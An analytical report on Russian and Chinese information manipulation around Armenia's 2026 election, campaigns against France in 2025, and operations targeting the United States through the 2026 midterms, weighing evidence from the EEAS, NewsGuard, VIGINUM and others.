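In March 2026 the EEAS predicted that Russian operations would use infrastructure in Armenia comparable to what it had seen in Moldova before Armenia's election on 7 June. False stories similar to those about Moldova were already accusing Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan of corruption, exploiting minors and serving the West. They also claimed that Armenia was about to lose its sovereignty to Turkey and Azerbaijan, just as the stories about Moldova claimed it would lose its sovereignty to Romania. In November 2025 DFRLab had documented a forged France 24 report that spread a false nuclear story about Armenia's relations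 with France.

Several of the methods appeared during the campaign. Polskie Radio's *Armenia election campaign hit by Russian disinformation, online influence schemes, analysts say* (2026) reports both disinformation and paid online influence. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) describes inauthentic accounts that spread false content about the government and the electoral process. It also reports that several fact-checking organisations found an increase in coordinated disinformation from abroad.

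Reports differ on how much this mattered in the campaign. ISHR's *Anatomy of Manipulation* describes an "unprecedented level" of outside interference in the information space, mainly from Russian networks. ODIHR found that content from inauthentic accounts "did not feature prominently" in the campaign debate. Both can be right, because voters and candidates may not discuss even a large volume of posts. Some of the manipulation was also domestic, and candidates were among those who shared AI-generated material to discredit their opponents.

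Russia also applied much more pressure openly. It restricted Armenian exports and threatened economic and security consequences if the country moved closer to the EU. ODIHR saw this as direct pressure on voters to support the opposition. The Armenian authorities also faced similar criticism, because their investigations into vote-buying concentrated on the main opposition parties and created an impression of selective enforcement.

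Pashinyan's party won with 49.8% of the vote. Within hours, Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, alleged "unprecedented Western pressure". The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, identified three false narratives that Russian officials and commentators used to discredit the result, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia recycles its Moldova script to brand Armenia’s election illegitimate, ISW says* (2026).

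The EEAS was therefore right about the general methods, but these were not hard to predict, since Overload and Storm-1516 had already turned to Armenia months before the EEAS published its forecast. The more specific forecast, that the two operations would build up an infrastructure like the one in Moldova, remains unconfirmed. ODIHR's conclusions do not link the inauthentic accounts to either operation, and confirming the forecast would require a count of the two operations' Armenian websites, videos and accounts in the spring of 2026.

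## Why was France the second most frequent target without a national election?

On 9 September 2025 Mash, a Russian Telegram channel close to the Kremlin, published the forged French military map that shows Ukraine partitioned. Five days earlier the "Coalition of the Willing", a group of states led by France and Britain, had met in Paris, where 26 countries promised to contribute to a support force for Ukraine after a ceasefire. The forgers misrepresented this promise as a plan to take Ukraine's land and resources. According to the Russian outlets that spread the map, France would get the minerals of the Zhytomyr, Kharkiv and Sumy regions, Britain would control the main transport routes, and Poland and Romania wanted the land along their borders.

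Mash credited the map to KillNet, a hacker group that had supposedly broken into a French military network. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking organisation, points out that KillNet had largely disbanded by December 2023, so the name probably served to make a forgery look like a leak. The map uses Russian forms of city names, such as "Kharkov", and shows Crimea as Russian, which France has never accepted. It also misspells the name of the French general supposedly responsible for it, according to *Russian disinformation falsely claims Coalition of the Willing plans to 'occupy' Ukraine* (Jones, 2025). Kremlin-aligned media repeated the story, and somebody turned it into an AI-generated video resembling a news report. Users on X added corrections to some of the posts, but copies on Facebook and Instagram had none.

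The EEAS recorded 107 incidents against France in 2025, compared with 71 against Germany, which held a national election that year. One reason suggested by the map is France's support for Ukraine. President Emmanuel Macron's prominence, the political crisis at home, rivalry with Russia in Africa and close monitoring by VIGINUM could also have raised the number. The EEAS has not broken down the 107 incidents by motive, so the evidence for each reason has to come from individual cases and other organisations' counts.

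### Support for Ukraine

Storm-1516's false claims about France closely followed visits, statements and meetings in which Macron backed Ukraine, according to *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals*, a NewsGuard analysis by Huet, Sadeghi and Labbe. A French military officer told them in April 2025 that Storm-1516 was among the first groups to act whenever French support increased, and that others followed. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because Macron speaks about Ukraine so often that almost any false story would appear soon after one of his statements.

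Huet, Wolf and Maitland (2026), in *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine's European Allies Funding its Defense*, found 30 false claims from Storm-1516 about France or Germany in 2025, up from 12 in 2024. Seventeen targeted France, 12 targeted Germany and one targeted both. Claims about the United States fell from 11 to one, while American aid to Ukraine fell by 99%. Huet and colleagues conclude that the operation shifted towards the countries replacing American support.

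Claims about the United States would probably have fallen anyway after its 2024 presidential election. Military aid does not explain the order of the European targets either. Germany gave the most in 2025, about €9 billion, and held an election, yet France attracted more claims. Macron's calls to send European troops to Ukraine may have mattered more to Moscow than the amount of aid France gave.

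Still, the attacks could grow without a national election. Claims about the two countries rose from 12 in the first half of 2025 to 18 in the second, when neither had a national vote.

Russian officials also attacked French policy openly. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, claimed that a French decree of 31 October 2025 allowed private military companies to operate in support of Ukraine, and presented it as preparation for "direct participation" in the war. StopFake found that the decree set rules for civilian companies that carry out training and technical missions under international military cooperation. It did not authorise mercenaries. The SVR misrepresented a real document that few people would read, in a way that fit the same story as the map.

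### The Macrons as characters

Ten of the 21 Storm-1516 claims about France between January 2025 and February 2026 attacked Macron or his wife Brigitte personally. The allegations included a failed IQ test, a lost testicle and an affair with a man who later died of AIDS.

The operators often start with someone who has a real connection to the Macrons. In early February 2025, a video on X appeared to show Lionel Torres, a former pupil of Brigitte Macron, accusing her of sexually abusing him when he was 12. The real Torres, a civil servant living near Lyon, told Huet and colleagues that she had taught him but that he had never made the video or the accusation. Someone had apparently used face-swapping software to put his features on another person, and had added genuine yearbook pictures. The speaker's lips did not match his words, and he had a heavy Slavic accent.

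The story about the affair shows how quickly such a claim could travel:

| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 March | A YouTube video shows a supposed AIDS activist, "Réaulf Fleming", who says his late brother Dimitri had sex with Macron |
| 29 March | SeneNews and ActuCameroun, two West African news sites, publish the claim |
| By 1 April | Portal Kombat's sites pick it up |

Fleming and Dimitri are real people who posed for photographs with Macron on the Caribbean island of Saint-Martin in 2018. They are cousins, though, and the AIDS organisation named in the video had never heard of Fleming. The claim drew 14.6 million views.

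Macron's fame makes such stories easier to promote and helps explain the form of the attacks, but it does not explain why France had more incidents than Germany. Eight of the 13 claims about Germany in Huet and colleagues' count attacked Merz personally, a larger proportion than the Macrons' share of the French claims. Operators seem to attack whoever leads a country they want to weaken.

### The tissue on the train

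Macron's prominence matters more when operators use real footage, because journalists film a president almost everywhere he goes. On 9 May 2025 they filmed Macron, Merz and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, on a train to Kyiv. Macron picked up a crumpled tissue from the table. Social media users claimed that the tissue was a bag of cocaine and that Merz had hidden a spoon.

The first viral posts probably came from authentic users, according to Bot Blocker, an account that analyses automated activity. In *How Russia Got Everyone in France Talking About Macron's Tissue*, an article for a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, Query doubts this because one early account's name ended in random digits, as Russian bots' names often do. But X also suggests such names to ordinary people, so the name is weak evidence that the account was a bot.

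Kremlin-aligned Telegram channels then spread the claim. The American conspiracy theorist Alex Jones posted it on 11 May, as PolitiFact documented. By the next morning his post had more than 20 million views, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian Foreign Ministry accuses Macron and Merz of drug use* (2025). Many of the accounts used a low-quality copy of the Associated Press footage, in which the tissue was harder to recognise. EWN (2025) reported that Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, repeated the accusation. Nicolas Dupont-Aignan, who leads a small French far-right party, also repeated it.

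If Bot Blocker is right, Russian officials and media amplified a rumour that people were already sharing, and much of the audience came from an American broadcaster. An analyst could still count the coordinated part of the amplification as an incident, but it would be wrong to attribute all of the story's views to the Kremlin.

Later that month, a camera caught Brigitte Macron shoving her husband's face as their plane door opened. Macron said the video was real but that people had misinterpreted it. Disinformation experts thought Russia was using the video to make him look weak, according to Michigan Public's *A video of the French president's wife shoving him went viral* (2025).

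### Borrowed newspapers and journalists

In April 2025, NewsGuard noted that Storm-1516 had not yet built a network of fake local news sites for France like those it had used in the United States and Germany. Storm-1516 soon built one, and NewsGuard later identified 139 sites in it, close to the 141 that Recorded Future counted.

From July the operators increasingly imitated real outlets instead of inventing them. They copied logos, registered similar web addresses and put the names of real journalists on the articles. By February 2026 they had used the names of at least nine journalists, from outlets including *Le Monde*, *Le Figaro* and France Télévisions. One article, published under the name of Victor Cousin of *Le Parisien* on a site imitating *FranceSoir*, used forged emails to link Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. *FranceSoir* itself regularly publishes false claims, so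 readers who trusted it may have been especially receptive. The story spread in 38,000 posts on X and drew 20.4 million views.

Influence operations also imitate French media to affect politics in other countries. On 25 June 2025, a site called CourrierFrance24.fr, which imitated the broadcaster France 24, claimed that the French nuclear company Orano was secretly shipping depleted uranium waste to a national park in Armenia. The article also claimed that a French shell company had given €1.6 million to a foundation run by the Armenian prime minister's wife. A network of fake accounts on X spread the article, according to DFRLab's *How a forged France 24 report fueled a radioactive lie* (2025).

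The story damages France's reputation, but its main political use was in Armenia. Other false stories also presented Armenia's leaders as servants of France, according to the EEAS. France could therefore be a target in incidents connected with other countries' elections.

Even stories about French politics mostly circulated outside France. The five Storm-1516 claims about France that NewsGuard tracked between December 2024 and March 2025 appeared in 38,877 posts, of which only 1,284, or about 3%, came from accounts based in France. Account locations are not always reliable, and French people can read posts from abroad, but operators who wanted only to influence French voters would have had little reason to spread the claims in 12 languages. They may also have wanted to damage France's standing among its partners.

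### Crisis at home

France's internal troubles gave operators plenty of material. In March 2025 a court barred the far-right leader Marine Le Pen from the 2027 presidential election. Parliament brought down François Bayrou's government on 8 September. His successor, Sébastien Lecornu, resigned four weeks later, and Macron then reappointed him. A French official told NewsGuard that Storm-1516 also used disputes such as the farmers' protests, and that its operators had "a fairly nuanced understanding" of French debates.

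However, the best-documented stories rarely concerned the budget, the prime ministers or Le Pen's trial. Of NewsGuard's five early claims, two were smears against the Macrons and one was that Zelensky had secretly bought a French bank. The other two showed a supposed migrant confessing to raping a child and supposed Islamist fighters threatening to burn down Notre-Dame. Both exploited fears about immigration and Islam that long predated the government crisis.

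Some false stories used French events that people were already following to attack Ukraine. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, a fake news video claimed that the jewels had turned up in the home of Timur Mindich, a Ukrainian businessman and former associate of Zelensky who was caught up in a corruption scandal. DW found that the English and French versions had 2.4 million views each and the German version had 1.6 million.

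The domestic crisis was therefore probably a secondary reason. It gave operators more opportunities, but not necessarily their motive. Such material also came from foreign sources other than Russia. When student protests broke out in September 2026, external actors including Trump's MAGA movement presented them as proof that the French state had fallen, according to EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026).

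### Rivalry in Africa

France has lost much of its influence in its former African colonies. Its troops left Mali in 2022, then Burkina Faso and Niger in 2023, and the military governments there turned to Russia for help. Russia has an interest in keeping France out.

The EEAS describes a dense cluster of channels aimed at sub-Saharan Africa, mainly in French and English. Russian state outlets such as Sputnik Africa and RT in French supply much of the material, and local accounts and pages pass it on. The channels often claim that Ukraine helps terrorists in Africa while Russia brings stability. The EEAS believes Russia also wants to damage the EU's relations with African countries by reminding them that Europe supports Ukraine.

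Africa may therefore account for some of the incidents against France, but the share is unknown. A French-language story for readers in Mali may attack Ukraine, the EU or the Malian opposition without mentioning France. In the Fleming case, the African sites only laundered a smear that may have been meant for readers in Europe.

### China and the Rafale

The main non-Russian case began with a real military loss during four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Pakistan, which used Chinese-made J-10 fighters, claimed to have shot down five Indian aircraft, including three Rafales made by the French company Dassault Aviation. The head of the French air force said he had seen evidence of three Indian losses, including one Rafale. *La crise indo-pakistanaise du printemps 2025* (Malinbaum, 2025), a study for a French research institute, also puts the probable losses at three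 or more, including one Rafale.

It was the first known loss of a Rafale in combat, and countries that had bought the jet had good reason to ask questions. French officials told the Associated Press that a disinformation campaign then exaggerated what had happened. The Independent's *France says China used embassies to undermine sales of French fighter jet* carried their account of manipulated pictures of wreckage, AI-generated content and video-game footage presented as combat. More than 1,000 social media accounts created as the fighting began also promoted Chinese technology as superior.

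According to a French intelligence service, defence attachés at Chinese embassies made the same argument in person. In meetings with officials from countries that had ordered or might order Rafales, they said the jet had performed poorly and recommended Chinese weapons. France learned of the meetings from the countries the attachés had approached.

The evidence of China's involvement is strongest for the least deceptive part of the campaign, in which attachés praised Chinese aircraft and criticised a competitor's. That is a normal part of an attaché's job, even if he exaggerates. The fake accounts and pictures fit the definition of FIMI much better, but French military officials said they had not been able to link the online campaign directly to the Chinese government.

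An American report made a stronger accusation, then had to correct it. In November 2025 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chapter 2 U.S. China Security and Foreign Affairs Year in Review* (2025), part of its annual report to Congress, accused China of using fake accounts to spread AI images of supposed Rafale debris. The Commission's *Errata to 2025 Annual Report* (2025) changed three important details:

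| | Original report | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Material China spread | AI and video-game images of debris | Mislabelled photographs and video-game clips |
| Aircraft China promoted | J-35 | J-10 |
| Indonesia's Rafale order | Chinese officials persuaded it to halt the purchase | They reportedly tried but failed |

The corrected report still says that China "actively participated" in the disinformation campaign, but it no longer attributes this to French intelligence. It also notes that Indonesia confirmed the purchase of 42 J-10s in October. The purchase does not prove that the campaign worked, because Indonesia had a real combat result to consider as well as the false pictures.

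The claim about AI images should therefore no longer be credited to the Commission. It now depends on the French officials, who mentioned AI-generated content without saying how much there was or who made it. The original version had already spread widely through a Reuters story, which Arab News reproduced in *China ran campaign to discredit French Rafale fighter after India-Pakistan conflict* (2025).

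China's defence ministry called the French allegations "pure groundless rumors and slander", and the foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said the Commission's report was false and the Commission had "no credibility at all". Pakistan also had reasons to talk up its success, so some of what looks like a Chinese campaign may have been Pakistani. The French Navy later rejected a report by the Pakistani broadcaster Geo TV that a French commander had confirmed Pakistan's air superiority, according to Republic World's *French Navy Debunks Pakistan's Rafale Claims, Calls It 'Misinformation and Disinformation'*.

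China can account for only a limited part of France's total. Even if every incident the EEAS attributed to China had targeted France, at least 70 of the 107 would remain.

### Provocations in the street

Some operations begin with a physical act that people can photograph. In October 2023, Stars of David appeared on buildings in and around Paris, and more than 1,000 bots linked to Russia shared pictures of them. According to Fortune's *Russia intensifies disinformation campaigns against France* (2024), a French intelligence report concluded that Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, had ordered the graffiti and was responsible for the later vandalism of a memorial to people who rescued Jews from the Holocaust.

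On 9 September 2025 worshippers and police found pigs' heads outside at least nine mosques in the Paris area. Several of the heads had Macron's name written on them. French prosecutors said foreigners had left the heads and quickly gone abroad. Later that month Serbian police arrested 11 people suspected of leaving the heads and of throwing green paint at Jewish sites in Paris. Serbia's interior ministry said the group had acted on the instructions of a foreign intelligence service, but did not name it.

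The timing suited anyone who wanted to inflame tensions, because Bayrou's government had fallen the day before and nationwide protests were due the day after. Mash published the forged map on the same day, 9 September, but there is no evidence that the same people planned both.

The graffiti case is better documented as information manipulation because investigators identified both the people who ordered it and the bots that spread the pictures. The public evidence on the pigs' heads is mainly about the people who placed them. The perpetrators may not have needed bots, since news media would report such an attack anyway. The EEAS includes sabotage and similar acts in its work only when they come with an information campaign based on fabricated content or accounts.

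Such an operation is hard to debunk because the heads and the fear they caused were real. Officials could say who had probably placed the heads, but they could not deny the incident.

### A coup made for clicks

In December 2025 an AI-generated video showed a supposed television reporter announcing a coup in France. It drew more than 13 million views on Facebook. Macron said that a worried African head of state had written to ask him what was going on. He also complained that Meta, which owns Facebook, had at first refused to remove the video. The video's creator was reportedly a private individual abroad who wanted to make money from it.

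The video was foreign, deceptive and about French politics, but it lacked the coordination that FIMI requires. Its maker posted a sensational fake and relied on Facebook's recommendation system to spread it, without running a network of accounts or working with a state. Neither the maker's private status nor the motive would rule the video out, as the EEAS lists financial gain among the possible aims of those it tracks.

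But if a Russian network knowingly spread the video through fake accounts, that would be an incident, even though Russia had no part in making it. Analysts would then need to record who made the video separately from who spread it. Otherwise, any popular AI fake about Macron could be counted as evidence of a foreign state's campaign.

### Does France look harder?

VIGINUM, France's agency for detecting foreign information manipulation, is the best known of its kind in Europe. It has a wider mandate and a larger budget than its German counterpart, and it exposed one campaign against Macron within two days, according to EUalive. VIGINUM's work could raise France's total, because the EEAS's sample includes activity that public reporting has linked to information manipulation.

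But organisations that do their own monitoring also found more activity against France than against Germany:

| Measure | France | Germany | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEAS incidents in 2025 | 107 | 71 | 1.5 |
| Storm-1516 claims in 2025, from Huet and colleagues | 18 | 13 | 1.4 |
| Storm-1516 sites, from Recorded Future | 141 | 94 | 1.5 |

The ratios are close partly by luck, because the three rows count different things and two cover a single operation. Investigators also read one another's work. Even so, the operators chose how many French sites to build, and VIGINUM's budget did not influence that choice. Close monitoring may have added incidents to the French total, but it probably did not put France ahead of Germany by itself.

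Operation Overload does less to explain France's high position. The EEAS found that France's share of the operation's output fell in 2025. Huet and colleagues counted only 45 of its videos about France and Germany that year, compared with 57 in the first two months of 2026.

### Exposure as a policy

France has chosen to answer many of these operations in public. On 29 April 2025 its foreign ministry accused Russia's GRU of years of attacks on French interests, going back to Macron's 2017 election campaign. VIGINUM's report on Storm-1516 followed in May. The ministry also expects its embassies to take part in this work every day.

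The French government's replies are often mocking. When the cocaine rumour spread, the Élysée wrote that disinformation could "make a simple tissue look like drugs", and Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot called the hoax "irresponsible—and lame". In September the foreign ministry's new X account, French Response, pointed out the spelling mistakes on the forged map. It later rebutted the Epstein story.

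A quick reply gives journalists something to quote and lets other governments know that a document is false. It can also spread a minor rumour further, as German officials feared. But the tissue story was already on national television and had millions of views, so silence would have achieved little. France's approach works best when officials can judge how far a story has spread, which is one reason to have a monitoring agency.

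### The municipal elections of March 2026

Before the municipal elections of March 2026, VIGINUM published a guide to help local politicians recognise influence campaigns. France's network for protecting elections then identified four suspected cases of foreign digital interference, according to Euronews (2026).

One new operation, which VIGINUM named Rokh Solis, used four websites with shared technical features, and suspicious accounts promoted the sites on TikTok, Instagram, X and Facebook, according to the Social Science Research Council's *VIGINUM Technical Report*. VIGINUM concluded that the campaign met its criteria for foreign digital interference.

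In Marseille, a blog by a supposed former associate of the left-wing candidate Sébastien Delogu accused him of destroying the writer's life. Posters around the city carried a QR code linking to the blog. Briefly's *France suspects foreign interference in key mayoral races*, which quotes AFP, reports that VIGINUM had found suspicious websites and accounts targeting one party's candidates in Marseille and Toulouse. The sites and accounts had "foreign technical markers", which suggest an origin abroad but do not establish that a state was responsible.

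Support for Ukraine does not explain this choice of target well, because Delogu's party, La France insoumise, was in opposition and did not control military aid. Different foreign actors may have different reasons for interfering in France, so an explanation that fits Storm-1516 may not fit a new operation.

Euronews' *French Municipal Elections Hit With Foreign Interference Allegations* (2026) reported that François Piquemal, the party's defeated candidate in Toulouse, filed a criminal complaint and asked for the result to be annulled. The article also quotes a claim that hostile posts, apparently online for about four hours, had certainly affected the second round because thousands of people could have seen them. That possible exposure does not prove that any votes changed. The complaint does identify a real weakness, though, because the posts appeared during the legal silence before the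 vote, when candidates may no longer campaign. Even if VIGINUM had detected a false claim at once, its victim would have had difficulty answering it.

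## Why was the United States a target?

Like France, the United States held no national election in 2025, but it was a target in 51 of the 540 incidents, or about one a week. The EEAS reports that manipulators exploited strains in the transatlantic relationship, that Storm-1516 built one of its five website networks for American audiences, and that Spamouflage published cartoons about the EU's dependence on Washington. It does not say when the 51 incidents took place, how many it attributed to Russia or China, or how many involved AI. It does not name President Donald Trump among the leaders targeted by personal attacks, but its list gives only examples.

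Cases documented by other investigators suggest that Russia mainly wanted to weaken American support for Ukraine, which the American government was already reducing in 2025, and that China wanted to separate Europe from the United States. If a set of leaked documents is genuine, one Chinese company was also collecting information on American politicians.

### Russia turns towards Europe

Russian operations shifted their main focus to Europe in 2025 "while keeping some room for manoeuvre", according to the EEAS. They treated the EU as an adversary but "showed inconsistency regarding the US". The EEAS does not explain this inconsistency or give examples of it.

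The most likely explanation is the Trump administration's policy on Ukraine. In February 2025 the United States voted with Russia against a UN resolution condemning the invasion, and in March it briefly suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Kyiv. Moscow had little reason to antagonise a president who was pressing Ukraine for concessions. But in October the administration imposed sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies. If Russian propagandists adjusted to each decision, they would have praised Washington in some months and attacked it in others.

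This explanation is consistent with the drop in Storm-1516's claims about the United States that NewsGuard found in 2025, but the end of the 2024 presidential campaign could also explain it. The operation returned to American politics in the autumn of 2026, before the midterm elections and under the same president, so the election calendar must explain part of the drop.

The operators had also prepared to return. They registered their new American websites nine days after Trump's inauguration, then kept most of them in reserve. This may be what the EEAS meant by "room for manoeuvre".

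### The USAID video

The best-documented American case of 2025 was about Ukraine. On 5 February, a video in the style of the entertainment programme E! News claimed that USAID, the US foreign aid agency, had paid Hollywood stars to visit Ukraine. It listed $20 million for Angelina Jolie, $8 million for Orlando Bloom, $5 million for Sean Penn, $4 million for Ben Stiller and $1.5 million for Jean-Claude Van Damme. The supposed aim was to make President Zelensky more popular abroad, especially among Americans.

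*False claims USAID paid celebs to visit Ukraine* (Atkinson, 2025) reports that a conservative account on X helped spread the video, which drew millions of views. Elon Musk and then Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, shared it. Meduza (2025), an independent Russian news outlet, reports that Trump Jr. added that USAID might prove to be the biggest fraud ever committed against the American people.

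The story was false. E! News told Ahmed that it had not made the video (*No, USAID didn't pay Hollywood actors millions of dollars to visit Ukraine*, 2025). Stiller said he had paid for his own trip, and Penn's lawyer said Penn had too.

Meduza attributes the video to Matryoshka, the operation the EEAS calls Overload, and the method fits. The BBC's *False video claims Hollywood stars were paid by USAID to visit Ukraine* says only that the video had the hallmarks of a Russian operation the broadcaster had investigated before.

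Only the video's production and first release were covert. Musk and Trump Jr. then shared it under their own names, and there is no evidence that either knew where it came from. Both had political reasons to welcome it. The administration was already putting nearly all of USAID's staff on leave, and Musk was leading the government's cost-cutting campaign. The video added a new accusation, linked to Ukraine, to the existing attacks on the agency.

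The video, like the forged French map, attacked two countries at once, and its intended audience was largely American. The EEAS does not say whether the video is among the 51 incidents.

### Los Angeles and Charlie Kirk

Two later events also gave foreign propagandists an opportunity. In June 2025, protests against immigration raids broke out in Los Angeles, and Trump sent in National Guard troops and Marines. On 10 September, a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah.

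Both were the kind of event the EEAS associates with manipulation. It found that operators exploited demonstrations and riots throughout the year to make countries look chaotic. But its account of 2025 doesn't mention Los Angeles or Kirk, so it is impossible to tell whether they contributed to the American total.

Foreign state media cover such events openly and at length, which makes it easy to overestimate covert activity. If a Russian or Chinese broadcaster uses genuine pictures of burning cars in Los Angeles to argue under its own name that America is falling apart, it is spreading propaganda without deceiving viewers about the facts or the speaker. It would come much closer to the EEAS's definition if it passed off old footage as new or used fake accounts to circulate its report.

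After Kirk's death, Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, said that bots from Russia and China were spreading disinformation and encouraging violence. To test this claim, investigators would need to know which accounts he meant and what connected them to either country. Hostile messages alone would not identify a foreign operation, because many real Americans were also posting angrily about the killing.

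### Chinese cartoons and songs

Spamouflage, a China-aligned network of fake accounts, published at least 50 AI-generated cartoons that portrayed the EU as subordinate to the United States. Few people engaged with the posts, but the EEAS believes the operators wanted to make this opinion seem widespread by repeating it in many versions.

The EEAS describes the cartoons as an attack on both the EU and the United States, but they seem more insulting to Europeans and more likely to interest them. An American reader has little reason to object to a picture of Europe following Washington's orders. If analysts counted such cartoons as incidents against the United States, some of the incidents in the US total were attempts to influence Europe.

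The cartoons matched China's wider messages in 2025. Chinese outlets presented the EU as following American policy on Gaza and Ukraine. When Trump changed American trade policy, they argued, particularly around the EU-China summit in July, that Europe should work more closely with China. Both messages encouraged Europeans to distance themselves from Washington.

Chinese state media also used AI openly. In April 2025 the broadcaster CGTN answered Trump's tariffs with a satirical song, *Look What You Taxed Us Through*, which it labelled as AI-generated. The state news agency Xinhua released *T.A.R.I.F.F.*, a short AI-made film about a robot. Viewers could see who had published the videos and that they were political satire, and neither the use of AI nor the criticism of American policy makes such videos FIMI.

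According to the EEAS, CGTN's articles also reached readers through about a dozen seemingly independent websites, which used AI to rewrite and translate them, then published them as original work. Because the deception lay in hiding the source, an article could count as information manipulation even if everything in it was true.

### What the GoLaxy documents prove

Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University examined nearly 400 pages of leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese AI company with ties to the government. According to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025), the company had built profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders. It also appeared to be tracking thousands of right-wing influencers.

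The university has since released an archive of the papers. Its introduction, the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *The GoLaxy Documents*, describes a company that collects data, builds precise profiles and uses AI to spread propaganda on a large scale. Such a system could send different messages to different people, whereas Spamouflage's accounts have mostly posted the same messages for a general audience. Goldstein called it "a whole new level of gray zone conflict", meaning hostile activity short of war.

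The arrangement itself is plausible. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes how private Chinese companies have become part of the state's system of censorship, surveillance and propaganda because officials believed they could not control online debate alone. A contractor like GoLaxy would be normal in that system.

There is less evidence about what GoLaxy did. Vanderbilt University (2025) says the company "apparently" ran propaganda campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Lawfare omitted this qualification when it introduced an interview with the two researchers, describing the operations as already deployed there. The reported evidence for the United States consists of profiles. A profile of a senator could be the first step in an influence campaign, but a lobbying firm or an embassy might also compile one, so the profiles do not show that GoLaxy sent any messages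 to Americans.

The documents' age is another problem. According to a *New York Times* report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, most are undated, and most of the rest are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so they cannot explain the number of incidents in 2025. An employee unhappy about pay and working conditions appears to have leaked them. That motive does not make them false, but the employee may have chosen what to leak, and a company's internal papers may exaggerate what its products can do.

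GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing any work related to Hong Kong or other elections. It said its products relied mainly on open-source data and did not specially collect data on American officials. A company can build a profile of a politician entirely from public information, so this statement does not quite deny that the profiles existed. After the newspaper contacted it, GoLaxy began removing website references to its national security work for the Chinese government. When the story broke, Axios reported in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that it could not independently verify the documents.

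Accounts of the leak also differ in how they describe the 117 members of Congress. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, says that they were all Republicans, while Defense One and Axios mention no party. A list of only Republicans, together with the interest in right-wing influencers, would suggest that GoLaxy was studying the party in power, whereas a list from both parties could be a more general directory.

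### Washington stops watching

While these cases were coming to light, the US government was dismantling much of its own capacity to find others:

| Office | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|
| FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force | The attorney general disbanded it in February |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security | It put staff who worked on disinformation on leave in February, and further cuts followed |
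| State Department's office for countering FIMI | The secretary of state closed it in April |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center, under the director of national intelligence | The director announced in August that she would wind it down |

The order to disband the FBI task force came on 5 February, the day the fake E! News video appeared. CNN (2026) reported that the closed centres had helped warn the public when Chinese, Russian and Iranian spy services targeted Americans with election disinformation. The Department of Homeland Security also cut the teams that pass intelligence to local election offices and help them defend against cyberattacks. The armed forces could still carry out cyber operations against foreign operators, but voters would not learn from those operations that a video was fake.

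The administration accused these programmes of censoring Americans and interfering in US elections. It makes a similar charge against European regulation. At home, the concern is strongest when an agency asks a platform to remove posts, because they may be Americans' lawful opinions. It is much weaker when an agency announces that Russia made a video but does not ask for its removal. The government could have banned removal requests and kept the public warnings, but the closures ended much of both.

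The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns on voting rights, argues in *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) that the cuts left elections exposed and the government unready to respond to influence attempts by China, Russia and others. It also notes a contradiction in the administration's warnings about foreign disinformation during the conflict in Iran, which came after it had dismantled the centres that tracked such disinformation.

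The EEAS's data draws partly on public reports, some of which American agencies used to produce, so the closures probably lowered the American total. By contrast, VIGINUM continued to publish its findings in France, and Moldova had international help throughout its campaign.

The size of this effect is unknown, and other features of the sample work in the opposite direction. The EEAS took most of its data from X, where many posts are in English, and American universities and companies continued to investigate Russian operations. The fall in recorded incidents against the United States since 2023 is therefore too small to show that the country faced less manipulation. NewsGuard's figures are better evidence of a decline, but they cover only Storm-1516.

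Iranian operations are even harder to assess. The EEAS attributed none of the 540 incidents to Iran, so its American total does not measure Iranian activity. The US government closed the offices that might have filled this gap.

### The midterms of November 2026

Russian operations returned to American politics before the congressional elections of 3 November 2026. In September, *U.S. Intelligence Warns of Russian Disinformation Campaign Targeting 2026 Midterm Elections* (Torres, 2026) reported on classified assessments that the Kremlin had approved a covert online operation to undermine confidence in the vote. By late October, deepfake celebrities had been telling Americans for weeks not to vote for Democrats, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026).

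The public learned of the intelligence partly from Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, two Democrats who had seen it. They said a recent classified report showed that Russia opposed candidates of either party who had supported Ukraine. This describes Russia's aims more precisely than hostility to Democrats does, although the best-known fakes did attack Democrats. Outsiders could not check the report, and both men belonged to the party that most of the fakes attacked.

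One case shows how quickly Storm-1516 could still get a story to a large audience. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) followed two videos that made a baseless accusation against a Democratic candidate for the Senate:

| Time | What happened on X |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 20 October | A month-old account with few followers posts both videos, and 15 suspected bots share the post at once |
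| About 12 hours later | Three accounts with large followings publish one of the videos in new posts |
| Soon afterwards | Other accounts copy those posts into replies to politicians and journalists |
| Within 24 hours | One video reaches about 857,000 views, according to the security company Alethea |
| Late on Wednesday, 21 October | X has suspended the first account and one of the large ones, and the other two have deleted their posts |

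The first account's profile placed it in the United States, but X warned that it might be using a proxy to hide its location. One of the large accounts had advertised for paid partnerships. This is consistent with Storm-1516's earlier payments to influencers but does not prove that anyone paid for this post.

Darren Linvill, who studies foreign propaganda at Clemson University, and several research groups attributed the videos to Storm-1516. Linvill told NPR that the operation typically films real actors and uses AI to give them other people's faces. He said Ukraine remained Russia's main concern and that operators usually attach their stories to beliefs Americans already hold. Lisa Kaplan, who founded Alethea, thought the last wave of posts was meant less to change opinions than to make people angry or afraid enough to affect turnout.

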